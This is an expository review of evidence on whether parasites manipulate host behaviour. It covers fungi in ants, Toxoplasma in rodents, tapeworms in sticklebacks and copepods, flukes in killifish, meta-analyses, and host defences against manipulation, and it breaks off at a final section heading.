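Ants infected with the fungus *Ophiocordyceps* leave their usual routes, bite into a leaf vein and die there, where conditions suit the fungus's spores. In *Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks*, Fredericksen and colleagues (2017) used an electron microscope to image thin slices of tissue from infected ants that had just bitten down, and trained a computer program to pick out the fungal cells. The fungus had spread through much of the body and formed connected networks around muscle fibres, but the researchers found no fungal cells in the brain.

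The fungus may therefore control the jaws at the muscle. It could also release chemicals that reach the brain from elsewhere, which images of cells would not show. The networks around the muscles might mainly help it feed. Images show where a parasite is when the behaviour occurs, but testing whether those cells cause the bite would require disabling them or reproducing their effect.

Research on hairworms has a similar gap. Coates and colleagues ruled out dehydration as the reason infected crickets enter water. Other researchers studied one species of cricket and one of grasshopper, comparing proteins in the nervous systems of infected and uninfected insects at several stages of infection. They found differences in proteins linked to signalling between nerve cells. They also found signs that the worm promotes nerve cell death in the grasshopper but prevents it in the cricket, although both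 insects end up in the water. According to *Lessons in Mind Control*, no concrete evidence yet connects these changes to the leap into water. Some of the changes may result from carrying a worm that takes up much of the insect's body, or from the unusual activity itself.

### Immune and hormonal routes

An infected animal's immune system releases signalling molecules called cytokines, some of which act on the brain. The animal becomes less active and less interested in mating or company, which probably saves energy for its recovery. Many parasites already interfere with cytokines to avoid being killed. A little more interference could alter behaviour without the parasite having to enter the brain or get its own chemicals across the blood-brain barrier.

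Gammarids, small shrimp-like crustaceans, may be an example. Healthy gammarids dive when disturbed, but those infected with certain thorny-headed worms swim up towards the light and cling to floating debris, where water birds can eat them. Injecting uninfected gammarids with serotonin, another chemical that nerve cells use for signalling, produces the same behaviour, but this doesn't show what raises serotonin in infected ones. The dose needed is so large that the worm probably couldn't make enough itself. It more likely provokes its host into producing the serotonin, perhaps by disturbing the immune system.

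The wasp *Cotesia congregata* poses a similar puzzle. Its larvae grow inside the tobacco hornworm, a caterpillar, which moves and eats much less around the time they bore out. Octopamine, a chemical that insects release under stress and during infection, builds up in the caterpillar's blood because the body removes it more slowly, and the buildup disrupts swallowing. The larvae benefit from the host keeping still. But an insect with larvae chewing through its skin would presumably be under stress anyway, and researchers haven't found what slows the removal of octopamine.

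In both cases the host's own body produces the chemical that changes its behaviour. The parasite may have evolved to trigger that response, or may trigger it by accident while protecting itself from the immune system. The host may also be fighting the infection or trying to restore its normal chemistry. Because all of these could lead to the same measurement, Herbison and colleagues complain that few studies link a parasite's product to the change in its host.

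Herbison and colleagues compare the problem with tobacco addiction. Smoking releases dopamine in the brain, but researchers understood the connection only because they knew about nicotine, the substance in the smoke that causes the release. Herbison and colleagues call the parasite's equivalent of nicotine a manipulation factor, and for most parasites nobody has found one. Their examples include the hornworm's wasp and *Leishmania amazonensis*, a single-celled parasite that changes cytokine levels in the brains of mice and seems to make them anxious. It is unclear how the anxiety would help the parasite. They do count the jewel wasp's venom as an identified factor. The *egt* enzyme seems to qualify as well, though researchers have not settled how it affects climbing.

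Herbison and colleagues suggest finding more such factors by looking for parasite genes that become active when the host's behaviour changes, and then following what those genes produce. This could narrow the search considerably, but a parasite about to change hosts also has to prepare its own body for the move, so many of the genes that become active then may have nothing to do with manipulation.

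### *Toxoplasma* and the smell of cats

*Toxoplasma* breeds in cats and often reaches them inside a rat or mouse. Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald (2000), in *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii*, let rats explore outdoor pens with a different smell in each corner, including cat and rabbit. Uninfected rats avoided the areas that smelled of cat, but infected rats did not, and some seemed to prefer them. This looks like manipulation because the change is so specific to the one predator the parasite needs. The study made *Toxoplasma* perhaps the most famous example of manipulation by a parasite.

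In *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, Boillat and colleagues (2020) put infected mice through a wider range of tests. The mice were generally less anxious, explored more and lost some of their aversion to both cats and other predators. Those that had changed most tended to have the most parasite cysts in their brains, which the researchers took as an indirect measure of past inflammation. The loss of fear of cats may therefore be part of a general loss of caution that comes from the immune response to infection.

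The two studies used different animals and different tests, so they do not straightforwardly contradict each other. Boillat and colleagues had more ways of detecting a general change, and their result makes the specific version of the claim doubtful, at least in mice. A general change could still benefit the parasite where cats do most of the hunting, because a reckless mouse is more likely to be eaten by a cat. If foxes and owls do most of the hunting, the parasite may lose more often than it gains. The link with inflammation does not prove that inflammation causes the change, since mice with more cysts also have more of the parasite's other effects on the brain. A better test would be to reduce the inflammation in some infected mice, without removing the parasite, and see whether their caution returned.

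Researchers have proposed several routes by which *Toxoplasma* might act, and each has a problem:

- **Dopamine.** The cysts release an enzyme that helps to make dopamine, and infected nerve cells in a dish release more of it than uninfected ones. But uninfected rodents given a drug that raises dopamine become more anxious, while infected ones become less so.
- **Testosterone.** Infected male rats make more testosterone, which appears to change the activity of a gene in a brain region involved in fear. But researchers have not been able to reproduce testosterone's effects on behaviour in females, so this route struggles to explain the differences between the sexes.
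- **Inflammation.** Infection releases cytokines that can damage nerve cells. This would explain a general change more easily than one specific to cats, and the host's defences would do much of the work.

The cysts also seem to settle roughly at random in the brain, which doesn't suggest that the parasite targets one particular circuit. Several mechanisms may well act together. Describing the rodent's loss of caution as manipulation goes beyond the current evidence about how it happens.

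### Hunger as an explanation in sticklebacks

The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* passes from a copepod to a fish, the three-spined stickleback, and breeds in birds that eat the fish. Infected sticklebacks take more risks when a bird might be near. But the worm takes a good deal of its host's energy, and hunger alone could make a fish bolder, as in Jensen and colleagues' model. If this effect is large enough, the worm can get into a bird without any special means of changing the fish's behaviour.

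Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites*, separated the two explanations by putting worms of different ages in the same fish. A worm generally has to weigh about 50 milligrams before it can breed in a bird, so it dies if a bird eats its host before then. If a young worm can manipulate the fish, it should make the fish more cautious, and adding it to a fish with a mature worm should never make that fish bolder than the mature worm would alone. If hunger is the cause, a second worm of any age should make the fish bolder, because young worms also take energy.

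Researchers infected sticklebacks with parasitic worms on day 0, on day 31, on both days or not at all, and tested 110 fish up to four times each. During each test, they dipped a model heron's head into the tank and measured how soon the fish went back to feeding and how much it ate in the next five minutes. Fish with two worms tended to be the boldest. In the first test, when on average neither worm would have been ready to infect a bird, these fish already ate more than every other group. In the last test, they went back to feeding sooner than fish with only the older worm.

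The first of these results is stronger evidence, because by the last test some of the younger worms may have been nearly mature. Another possible explanation is that a young worm whose host is likely to be eaten soon might do best to mature early and add to the older worm's manipulation. Hafer and Milinski think this unlikely, because nearly all the younger worms should have weighed less than 25 milligrams during the first three tests, and an earlier study had found no worm that small able to establish itself in a bird.

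Their second experiment compared fish fed until they were full with fish starved for three days. If infected fish are bolder only because they are hungrier, feeding should remove the difference, whereas manipulation should continue in full fish. Full fish with worms were no bolder than full fish without them, which Hafer and Milinski count against manipulation. But infected fish weren't bolder when starved either, and those with mature worms were slower than uninfected fish to come out of hiding after the heron's attack. The experiment therefore can't show that feeding removed the effect, since the effect was also absent in starved fish.

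The cause may have been the size of the fish. Hafer and Milinski had chosen older, larger sticklebacks so that the worm wouldn't squeeze the gut and stop the fish from filling it. In a larger fish, a worm also takes a smaller share of the available energy. They argue that true manipulation should still work in such fish, but a worm might also need to be large relative to its host to manipulate it. The groups whose hiding they compared also had only 6 to 11 infected fish each. Earlier studies better support the hunger explanation, because they found that naturally infected sticklebacks were bold when hungry and about as cautious as uninfected fish when full.

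Energy drain alone could explain the behaviour, and the first experiment makes it the better explanation, though the worm may still benefit. Wild sticklebacks are usually smaller than those in the second experiment and are probably seldom full, so hunger could make them bold much of the time. A worm that evolved another way to make them bold might gain very little. In Starks's terms, boldness caused by energy drain would be passive manipulation, in which the host responds to infection much as it would to any shortage of food.

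### When one worm cancels another's effect

The same tapeworm seems to do more in its first host, a copepod. Young worms make the copepod less active, which should protect it from fish, until they are ready to infect a fish. *Camallanus lacustris*, a roundworm that breeds in perch, affects copepods similarly but more strongly. Hafer and Milinski (2016), in *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation*, asked what happens when one parasite in a copepod is ready to infect a fish and another is not.

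Researchers infected copepods with one parasite and then a second a week later, and compared them with copepods that had only one parasite or none. Each group had 30 to 40 animals. A device dropped the plate holding the copepods by about three millimetres to imitate a predator's failed attack. The researchers then tracked how soon each copepod moved again and how active it was.

| Older parasite, ready to move on | Younger parasite, not ready | Behaviour of the copepod |
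|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Roundworm | As if only the older parasite were there |
| Roundworm | Tapeworm | As if only the older parasite were there |
| Tapeworm | Roundworm | In between |

The older roundworm completely overrode the younger parasite, whichever species that was, while the older tapeworm did so only partly. Yet when alone, neither older parasite changed the copepod's behaviour much. They mainly cancelled the caution that the younger parasite would otherwise have caused.

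This could happen even if parasites haven't evolved ways to sabotage each other. Each parasite has to stop making its host cautious when it is ready to move to its next host. If both species make copepods cautious in a similar way, whatever the older one does to end its own effect could also end the younger one's. Hafer and Milinski prefer this explanation because it requires the fewest assumptions. The older parasite's greater size probably isn't the reason, since in an earlier experiment several young tapeworms were no better than one at resisting a single older tapeworm.

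Energy drain does not easily explain these results, because the tapeworm does not seem to deplete the copepod's reserves and a second parasite is unlikely to reverse a shortage of energy. The tapeworm probably uses a more specific method, though nobody has identified the substance involved. The same species may manipulate one host and only make the next one hungry, so evidence of manipulation at one stage of a parasite's life may not apply to another.

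### What these experiments prove about benefit

Randomly choosing which animals to infect can show that infection changes behaviour, but it doesn't separate the parasite's actions from the host's response, because both begin with the infection. The experiments with two worms go further by testing cases where hunger and manipulation should have different effects.

Deleting a gene and then restoring it can show that a parasite needs the gene to change its host's behaviour, at least in that host and under those conditions. But the gene's role may be indirect, as when *egt* keeps a caterpillar alive until it climbs. Injecting a substance into a healthy host tests whether the substance can cause the behaviour by itself, as the jewel wasp's venom can. Researchers studying serotonin in gammarids would also have to show that the worm raises serotonin levels.

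None of this shows that natural selection favoured the gene or product because of the behaviour. *egt* stops caterpillars from moulting, so they keep feeding, which may let the virus make more copies of itself. Nearly all baculoviruses that infect moths and butterflies carry the gene, including some that don't need it to make their hosts climb. Selection may therefore have favoured *egt* mainly for the extra copies, and where the gene affects how high up caterpillars die, that effect could have begun as a by-product.

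A bottle with a screen in it also has no rain, birds or other caterpillars feeding below, so dying near the top of one is weak evidence of how many new hosts the virus would reach in a forest. Researchers could put caterpillars infected with the natural or the altered virus on real trees and count how many others caught each virus. If the altered virus spread less, that might be because it made fewer copies of itself, so they would also need to place dead caterpillars carrying equal amounts of virus at different heights. The tapeworm's effect on sticklebacks needs a similar test with real birds, since returning quickly to food after a model heron's attack doesn't show that a fish is more likely to be eaten.

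## Field tests and meta-analyses of whether the change serves the parasite

If a parasite needs a bird to eat its host, the direct test of whether a change in the host helps the parasite is to offer birds infected and uninfected hosts and count how many of each they take. Poulin and Maure call this the "acid test" of manipulation, provided the conditions are realistic.

Examining what wild predators have eaten is easier, but the results can mislead. Lafferty and Morris (1996), in *Altered Behavior of Parasitized Killifish Increases Susceptibility to Predation*, point out that predators may prefer large, old prey, which have had longer to pick up parasites. Researchers also need to know how common infection is among the living prey. In one study, kestrels ate a higher proportion of infected voles than researchers found in their traps. Infected voles may be easier for kestrels to catch, or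 just less likely to enter traps.

### Killifish and birds

Lafferty and Morris avoided these problems by stocking the pens with fish themselves. They studied *Euhaplorchis californiensis*, a fluke that breeds in fish-eating birds in southern California. Horn snails eat the fluke's eggs in the birds' droppings. Larvae from the snails then infect killifish and form cysts on their brains, sometimes more than a thousand in one fish.

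They first watched 18 infected and 6 uninfected killifish in a shared tank, without knowing which were which. In half an hour, infected fish averaged 21 conspicuous actions, such as dashing to the surface or turning so that their sides flashed, while uninfected fish averaged about five.

They then set up two pens in a lagoon, each with 95 infected and 53 uninfected fish. Herons and egrets could feed in one pen, while netting kept birds out of the other so that the researchers could measure how many fish died or escaped for other reasons. Halfway through, the researchers swapped the fish and the netting between the pens, so that a fault in one pen would affect both groups. They counted the fish after 20 days.

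| | Uninfected fish, start and end | Infected fish, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Netted pen | 53, 50 | 95, 91 |
| Open pen | 53, 49 | 95, 44 |

After allowing for losses in the netted pen, Lafferty and Morris estimated that birds ate 47 of 91 infected fish and 1 of 50 uninfected ones. Infected fish became scarcer as the birds ate them, so comparing these proportions understates the difference in risk. The researchers therefore simulated the birds taking one fish after another, and estimated that an infected fish was 31 times as likely as an uninfected one to be eaten next. The estimate fell to about 10 times if they assumed that birds had taken all the missing fish.

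The direction of this result is much more certain than its size. There was only one open pen, and the estimate of 31 depends on a single uninfected fish. One more would have roughly halved it. Even the lower figure is above the range of 1.62 to 7.5 that Lafferty and Kuris cite from a review of eight earlier studies. They describe the killifish case as perhaps the strongest effect on record.

A fourfold difference in behaviour accompanied at least a tenfold difference in predation, so the size of a behavioural change can be a poor guide to how much the parasite gains. The fluke probably also loses little to predators that can't host it, since these small estuaries typically have no fish large enough to eat an adult killifish.

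The main weakness is that the infected and uninfected fish came from different places, after the researchers tried and failed to infect fish themselves. Fish from the infected population might have differed in some other way. But within that population, birds ate an estimated 37 of 46 heavily infected fish, compared with 10 of 45 lightly infected ones, which is hard to explain by where the fish came from.

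Bold fish might still pick up more flukes. Lafferty and Morris reply that the uninfected population should then have contained some conspicuous fish too, and they saw none. Six fish are too few to settle this. All the infected fish they dissected after the tank observations also had a second fluke in the liver. That fluke also breeds in birds, so the experiment could not show which parasite was responsible.

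One of the few earlier field experiments was on a fluke that makes coral polyps swell, turn pink and stop retracting. Butterfly fish, which the fluke needs to reach, fed more on the infected polyps. Infected corals did better when the fish could eat these polyps, apparently because the colony can regrow them. If so, the host may also benefit from the change, which is another reason not to include harm in the definition of manipulation.

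### Killifish raised and infected in tanks

Researchers eventually infected killifish in the laboratory. Weinersmith, Nadler and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Infections with Euhaplorchis californiensis and a Small Cyathocotylid Increase Conspicuous Behaviors*, raised fish from the eggs of parents that came from a lagoon with the fluke. They randomly assigned tanks to receive the brain fluke, a muscle-dwelling fluke, or only seawater. They exposed fish in the brain-fluke tanks to the fluke's larvae 52 times between the ages of one and eight months, which is closer to natural infection than a single large dose.

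Averaged over all measures and observation days, the brain fluke increased conspicuous behaviour by a factor of 1.8 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3). This supports the view that infection causes the behaviour. But the total number of conspicuous actions rose by a factor of only 1.4, compared with four in 1996, and this smaller increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

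Weinersmith and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weaker effect:

- Their fish were undisturbed, behind curtains and in front of remote cameras, whereas in 1996 people stood nearby and netted fish out one by one. The fluke dampens the brain's serotonin response to stress, so it may mostly affect how a fish behaves under threat.
- Their fish averaged only 2.2 cm, compared with about 6 cm in the pens. Other fish can eat killifish that small, and a fluke gains nothing by attracting them.
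- Their larvae came from a different lagoon from the parents of the fish, and might have been less able to manipulate them.
- Wild killifish carry other parasites, which may add to the effect.

The muscle fluke increased conspicuous behaviour 2.5 times, so a parasite doesn't have to be in the brain to have this effect. Both flukes breed in birds and might gain from the behaviour. But the fish might react this way to flukes in general, and testing that would require a parasite that gains nothing when a bird eats the fish. The experiment also included no birds, so the evidence that the fluke benefits still comes from the pens.

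### How often researchers run these tests

The killifish fluke is unusually well studied. For most of the 138 host-parasite pairings in Poulin and Maure's audit, researchers had only assumed that the change in behaviour helps the parasite. Some of the few predation tests took place in laboratories. Researchers had looked for a mechanism in fewer than a fifth of the pairings.

The share of studies in which researchers infected the animals themselves rose from zero in the 1970s to about half in the 1990s, then fell below 10% in the 2010s. Poulin and Maure attribute much of this drop to a growing number of studies on new host-parasite pairings, for which nobody has worked out how to infect the host in a laboratory. Tests with live predators also raise ethical problems when the host is a vertebrate.

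Detailed work has concentrated on a few animals. Of 126 studies in the later part of the audit, 34% dealt with two genera of thorny-headed worms, and 39% used hosts from the genus *Gammarus*. Researchers often choose such animals because they are easy to collect and keep, so findings from them may not hold for parasitic worms in general.

### What happens when the studies are pooled

Meta-analyses need a common scale for very different measurements. The usual one is the effect size, which is roughly

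effect size = (mean for infected hosts − mean for uninfected hosts) / standard deviation

An effect size of 1 means that the averages for infected and uninfected animals differ by one standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

In *Magnitude and direction of parasite-induced phenotypic alterations*, Fayard, Dechaume-Moncharmont and colleagues (2020) pooled 279 estimates from 81 studies of 13 species of thorny-headed worm. They counted a change as positive if it should help the worm reach its final host. Once the worms were able to infect that host, the average change was moderate and positive. The largest changes included reversed reactions to stimuli, such as moving towards something the host would normally avoid, and greater vulnerability to predators. Infected hosts also reproduced less and had weaker immune defences, which may save energy or protect the worm without making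 a predator more likely to catch the host.

Before the worms were ready to infect the next host, the changes tended to be in the opposite direction and about as large. This reversal is harder to explain as ordinary illness than a single change in behaviour, though Fayard and colleagues had few estimates from young worms. Their average also shouldn't be applied to other parasites, because biologists think the ancestor of all thorny-headed worms could already manipulate its hosts, and they believe this of few other groups.

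Hasik, de Angeli Dutra and colleagues (2023) carried out a broader meta-analysis, *Resetting our expectations for parasites and their effects on species interactions*. They combined 154 studies of many kinds of parasite, including viruses and fungi, to examine how infection affects a host's interactions with other organisms, such as predators and competitors. They found no consistent effect overall, and none on predation when they combined all kinds of parasite. But hosts did worse against predators if their parasites depended on trophic transmission (effect size −0.80, 95% confidence interval −1.56 to −0.05, where negative values mean harm to the host).

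The parasites that made their hosts easier to catch were those that need a predator to eat the host, as the manipulation hypothesis predicts. If infection simply weakened animals, many kinds of parasite should have this effect. This is probably the most useful result from the meta-analyses, but it isn't conclusive. The confidence interval almost reaches zero, and a formal test did not show that the effects of different kinds of parasite depended on whether the host faced predators, competitors or plant-eaters. Results also varied so much between studies that we can infer little about any particular worm from the average.

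### Effects that shrank over the years

Poulin (2000), in *Manipulation of host behaviour by parasites*, examined 137 comparisons from 30 studies and found that later studies tended to report smaller effects of parasites on host behaviour. The decline was clear among the 107 comparisons in which the parasite needed a predator to eat its host, with a rank correlation of −0.39 between effect size and year of publication. It was not significant among the other 30, where the correlation was −0.16.

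One explanation is publication bias. Researchers may have held back weak results while the idea was new, or journals may have rejected them, and such results became easier to publish once critics raised doubts. That would explain why the decline appeared mainly in studies that tested for manipulation. But there are only 30 comparisons, and the two correlations are close enough that their difference could be chance.

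The choice of species may also have mattered. Poulin found a similar decline in 14 estimates of how much infection increases predation. Five of the first six estimates were for thorny-headed worms, but only one of the later eight was. Since all 14 results were statistically significant, he thinks the move to parasites with weaker effects is the most likely reason for this decline. But it can't fully explain the decline in behavioural effects, because those also shrank among thorny-headed worms.

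Hasik and colleagues later found no sign of publication bias in their own collection. But that collection covered many kinds of parasite and interaction, so a bias confined to tests of manipulation could be hard to see. It seems safest to accept that manipulation happens and to treat the large effects in early papers as probable overestimates for parasites in general.

An earlier meta-analysis by Poulin found the greatest changes in host behaviour where the parasite seemed to gain nothing from them. He notes that publication bias may have distorted this comparison too. Even so, a dramatic change in a host is not good evidence of manipulation unless researchers also know what the parasite gains.

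### When the host's best response also helps the parasite

Even a clear gain for the parasite may not be enough to show manipulation. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the parasite only drains energy, and each fish adjusts three groups of hormones, which control appetite, growth and metabolism, to maximize its chance of surviving to adulthood. Infected fish ate more, took more risks and died more often, mostly from predation. When food was plentiful, they also grew faster and stored more energy than healthy fish, but heavily infected fish grew more slowly when food was scarce.

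In the model, a young parasite that still needed its host alive did best by taking a moderate amount of energy from it. An older one, ready to move into a predator, did better the more it took, because its host then fed more recklessly. A parasite could therefore make its host bolder at the right time just by growing hungrier as it aged. Biologists often treat such timing as a sign of manipulation, and the model weakens that argument.

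Infected fish in the model would also pass the predation test, since predators would catch more of them, which would benefit the parasite. A change that is merely the host's way of compensating can therefore improve the parasite's fitness, although Poulin and Maure write as if it would not. A predation test shows that a change helps the parasite, but not that selection on the parasite produced the change.

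Hunger doesn't explain every case. In the model, hunger always makes the fish bolder, so it can't explain why some hosts become more cautious than uninfected animals while their parasites are young. It also fits the killifish poorly, because Lafferty and Morris let their fish eat as much as they wanted, and the cysts probably take little energy.

Malaria is a real example of the problem. Infected mosquitoes are less attracted to people at first. Once the parasites are ready to infect a person, the mosquitoes are more attracted to people and tend to bite more of them in a night. Heil thinks this behaviour is probably the mosquito's own response, although its timing looks like manipulation. He describes experiments in which heat-killed bacteria, which cannot manipulate a mosquito, produced the same changes in behaviour and sense of smell.

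The nylon threads that Starks describes had a similar effect on paper wasps. Students implanted them to measure how much energy a wasp spends fighting a parasite. They expected the wasps to use more energy, but the wasps tended to use less, and in a field enclosure they were more likely to leave their nests. Workers infected with a real parasite, the insect *Xenos vesparum*, also become sluggish and leave. But they then gather with other wasps, survive the winter and join colonies in spring, where the parasite can infect the young. The parasite might still influence what the wasps do after leaving the nest.

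### Puppets and zombies

Writers often call infected animals zombies or puppets, which suggests that the parasite is in full control. In *When fiction becomes fact*, Doherty (2020) argues that this language has spread from the media into scientific papers over the past two decades, and that repeating it could distort how people understand manipulation. He discusses well-known cases where he thinks exaggerated claims have become accepted as fact.

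His evidence on the media is limited. To collect articles, he searched for "parasite" together with "manipulation", "mind", "hijack" or "zombie", and chose at random from the first five pages of results. Because he searched for the language he was studying, his sample cannot show how common it is in general. He also counted scientific papers by year, which is better evidence of a trend, but counting words doesn't show that they changed anyone's conclusions.

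His concern is still reasonable. Poulin thought that biologists liked the manipulation hypothesis partly because it put parasites "in the driver's seat", and Poulin and Maure's own audit opens under the heading "Parasites as Puppeteers". A researcher who pictures a puppeteer may not think to try dead bacteria or a nylon thread. This language also makes it easy to forget that a host may be acting for its own benefit.

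### By-products as the start of manipulation

Starks suggests that manipulation may often begin as a by-product of infection, which selection could then strengthen. If some worms inherit a tendency to make their hosts slightly hungrier, and birds eat more of the fish that carry those worms, selection could eventually make infected fish bolder than is best for the fish.

For this reason, Jensen and colleagues think that energy drain and manipulation need not be competing explanations. They also have no doubt that some cases are manipulation, including ants that spread the spores of a fungus and insects that guard the pupae of the wasps that fed on them. It is hard to see how an insect could benefit from guarding the wasps that kill it.

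The reply explains how manipulation could evolve, but it doesn't show that this happened in any particular case. If biologists counted every by-product that helps the parasite as an early stage of manipulation, no result could count against the hypothesis. To show that manipulation evolved this way, they would need to find that parasites differ genetically in how strongly they provoke the response, and that the ones that provoke it more strongly reach their next host more often. Evidence that the response goes beyond what is best for the host would also help.

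### The standard of proof

Poulin and Maure want three kinds of evidence, which other biologists had already recommended for decades. Researchers should infect hosts experimentally. They should show, under conditions as natural as possible, that the behaviour helps the parasite reach its next host. They should also find the mechanism that connects the parasite to the behaviour, which Poulin and Maure compare to the smoking gun in a murder case.

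None of these is enough without the others. The mosquitoes changed their behaviour after a controlled exposure to dead bacteria, and Jensen and colleagues' fish helped a parasite that could not manipulate them. Even when the mechanism is known, the benefit to the parasite can be unclear, as with the grooming that follows a jewel wasp's sting. Still, finding the mechanism is often the best way to tell manipulation from a host's own response. Heil would also measure the parasite's net fitness, which includes whatever it loses by manipulating its host.

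Poulin and Maure accept that a single study may not be able to do all this, so the evidence for most parasites will have to come from several. Results from separate studies can be hard to combine, as they are for the killifish fluke. The experiment that established a benefit to the parasite used wild adult fish with unknown histories, while the one that controlled infection used young fish that were not exposed to birds. The dampened serotonin response is a plausible part of the mechanism, but nobody has shown that it makes the fish easier to catch. A stronger test would raise infected and uninfected killifish to full size and put both in a pen that birds can reach.

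## Comparative evidence and a selection experiment on host defences

Manipulated hosts usually have fewer offspring, so selection should favour hosts that can prevent manipulation. In a 2012 afterword that Del Giudice quotes, the biologists Read and Braithwaite describe two kinds of defence. A host could kill or disable the parasite, or it could counter the manipulation, either by making its control of its own behaviour harder to disturb or by adjusting that control to compensate for the disturbance. Read and Braithwaite say that immunologists study how hosts kill parasites, but that "next to nothing is known about the other kind".

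Insects have many ways of avoiding or removing parasites. *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* (de Roode and Lefèvre, 2012) describes beetle larvae that brush off more than 60% of the worms attacking them, and termites that clean over 80% of the infectious fungal spores off their nestmates. Gypsy moth caterpillars avoid leaves with dead, virus-infected caterpillars on them. They also avoid leaves smeared with molasses, so they probably react to the mess rather than the virus. De Roode and Lefèvre distinguish such resistance from tolerance, which reduces the harm of an infection without reducing the infection.

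A host that resists manipulation may prevent the parasite from reproducing without killing it. If a tapeworm can't get its copepod eaten by a fish, it eventually dies with the copepod. Selection should then favour tapeworms that can overcome the copepod's resistance, so an arms race is possible even if the host never attacks the parasite.

### Four kinds of countermeasure

Del Giudice sorts possible countermeasures into four classes. He considers only the brain and the hormones that act on it, so his scheme doesn't cover a fungus that controls muscles or a worm that makes its host hungry.

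**Restricting access to the brain.** In vertebrates and some invertebrates, the blood-brain barrier keeps many parasites out of the brain. It also removes dopamine and some other signalling chemicals from the brain, which makes it harder for a parasite elsewhere in the body to alter behaviour by releasing them into the blood. Parasites can get around the barrier at weak spots, such as the passages for nerves, or act on the immune system or hormone glands instead. The parasite that causes sleeping sickness triggers the release of cytokines that help immune cells enter the brain, and it may get in the same way.

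Hosts can also evolve decoys. Some human immune cells carry a molecule resembling one that bacteria use to invade other cells, and these immune cells engulf the bacteria that attach to it. The gene for this decoy is among the fastest-evolving in the human genome, as expected in an arms race between host and parasite. It is less clear whether brain cells have decoys, though one of their surface molecules may act as a decoy for the rabies virus.

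**Making manipulation harder.** If a host's nerve cells become less sensitive to a chemical, or the host breaks the chemical down faster, a parasite has to make more of it to have the same effect. The host needs more too, but it is usually much larger and can produce the extra more easily. Parasites can share the work by infecting the host in larger numbers, or get the host to make the chemical, as *Toxoplasma* seems to do with dopamine. The jewel wasp injects a dopamine-like substance directly, but it is nearly as big as the cockroach it stings.

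A signalling chemical could also be poisonous to the parasite that makes it. Dopamine breaks down into compounds that damage proteins and DNA, and some green algae use dopamine to repel grazing animals. Nitric oxide, another signalling chemical in the brain, kills microbes, but many bacteria make their own and use it to protect themselves against antibiotics.

A host can make its signals harder to imitate by making them more complex, because a parasite can imitate a single chemical more easily than a particular combination released at particular times. Egg laying in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, for instance, depends on serotonin together with another substance. Timing matters for many hormones. One hormone normally triggers the release of other reproductive hormones, but a steady supply of it suppresses them, so a parasite that simply raised its level would suppress them too. Del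 Giudice cites an evolutionary model in which parasites took much longer to evolve effective false signals as the host's own signals became more complex. Parasites might respond with more complex manipulation, or bypass the signals by changing which genes the host's cells use.

Individual hosts might also differ in their signals, so that a manipulation that works on one fails on the next. The individual egg markings of some birds may work similarly against brood parasites. A microbe can evolve quickly inside a single host, but this may not help it much if it needs a predator to eat the host, because the manipulation then succeeds or fails only once, however many generations have lived there.

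**Increasing robustness.** A parasite may get past all these defences, and the host then needs its behaviour to keep working despite the interference. Del Giudice divides this robustness into three types:

- **Passive robustness** comes from how the system is built. *C. elegans* has three types of nerve cell for detecting heat and still avoids it after losing one of them. But a system with many separate pathways is hard to coordinate, so the pathways often meet at a few shared points. Parasites can attack those points, which may be why they so often affect dopamine and serotonin.
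- **Reactive robustness** is a response to interference. If a parasite raises the level of a chemical, feedback brings it back down. Stronger feedback resists interference better but makes behaviour less flexible, and it can make the system unstable when levels change quickly. A parasite might exploit that, or block the receptors that detect the change.
- **Proactive robustness** operates before any manipulation starts. An animal whose immune system detects an infection might become lethargic partly because a lethargic host is harder to send somewhere else. Over many generations, a species that often carries a serotonin-raising parasite might evolve a lower normal level of serotonin. Selection would then favour parasites that raise it further, and uninfected animals would have too little.

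### Candidates for defences

Del Giudice considers signals that are more complex or take more resources to produce among the more plausible of these ideas, and individual signatures among the more speculative. He doesn't claim to have shown that any of the mechanisms evolved to prevent manipulation. Nearly all of them have other uses. The blood-brain barrier also keeps out germs that don't manipulate their hosts, spare nerve cells help after a stroke, and pulses of a hormone can carry more information than a steady level.

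He points out that most known parasites alter the host's chemistry indirectly, as we would expect if hosts had evolved defences that made direct methods take more resources. But making large amounts of dopamine would be hard for a tiny parasite even if no host had ever evolved a defence. He also suggests that raising dopamine makes rats more fearful because their brains compensate for the sudden change, but the simpler explanation is that *Toxoplasma* doesn't act mainly through dopamine.

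Some defences may also have worked so well that parasites stopped using the methods they blocked. Biologists would then have trouble recognising these defences, since no parasite would still be testing them. This could well be true of some features of the brain, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because both the presence and the absence of a suitable parasite would fit it. The best tests are probably those Del Giudice himself recommends, such as comparing related hosts that face different parasites, or breeding hosts with and without a parasite and seeing what changes.

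### Why the victims are mostly small

Most of these defences require energy and extra nerve cells, and small animals have little of either to spare. Their thin nerve fibres carry signals more slowly and less accurately, and correcting the errors takes more energy. Low body temperature makes the signals noisier. Insects therefore rely on simple circuits, and a few "command" cells can control a complicated behaviour. Del Giudice thinks this partly explains why the most striking examples of manipulation involve ants, snails and small crustaceans. Large, warm brains can have several layers of protection, and he suggests a parasite may be too small and simple to overcome them.

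Ecology also limits defences. Selection won't favour a defence with serious drawbacks if infection is rare, or if the parasite kills its host only after the host has reproduced. In an ant colony, most workers don't reproduce, and the colony can lose a few without much harm. A defence that saves only the infected worker may therefore help the colony less than one that stops infection from spreading. Del Giudice proposes comparing related species with different social lives, which could show whether social insects really have weaker defences against manipulation.

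He concludes that no parasite has been shown to manipulate humans to its own advantage, apart from causing simple symptoms such as coughing and scratching. Predators now rarely eat people, so a parasite would gain little by making people easier to catch. The size and complexity of the human brain may also protect against manipulation. Rabies is the main evidence against the brain explanation, since the virus causes agitation, heavy salivation and fear of water in people much as it does in other animals. People almost never pass rabies to each other, so these symptoms are probably by-products in humans, but they still show that a virus can change the behaviour of a very large-brained animal in a coordinated way.

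Rabid dogs are also a problem for the argument about size. They are warm-blooded and much larger than any ant, and their biting spreads the virus. Poulin and Maure also found in their audit that biologists have looked for manipulation mainly in animals that are easy to keep, so large manipulated hosts may be underrepresented in the literature. It seems reasonable that energy is one influence among several, but nobody has tested this by comparing defences across hosts of different sizes.

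### Breeding copepods to resist

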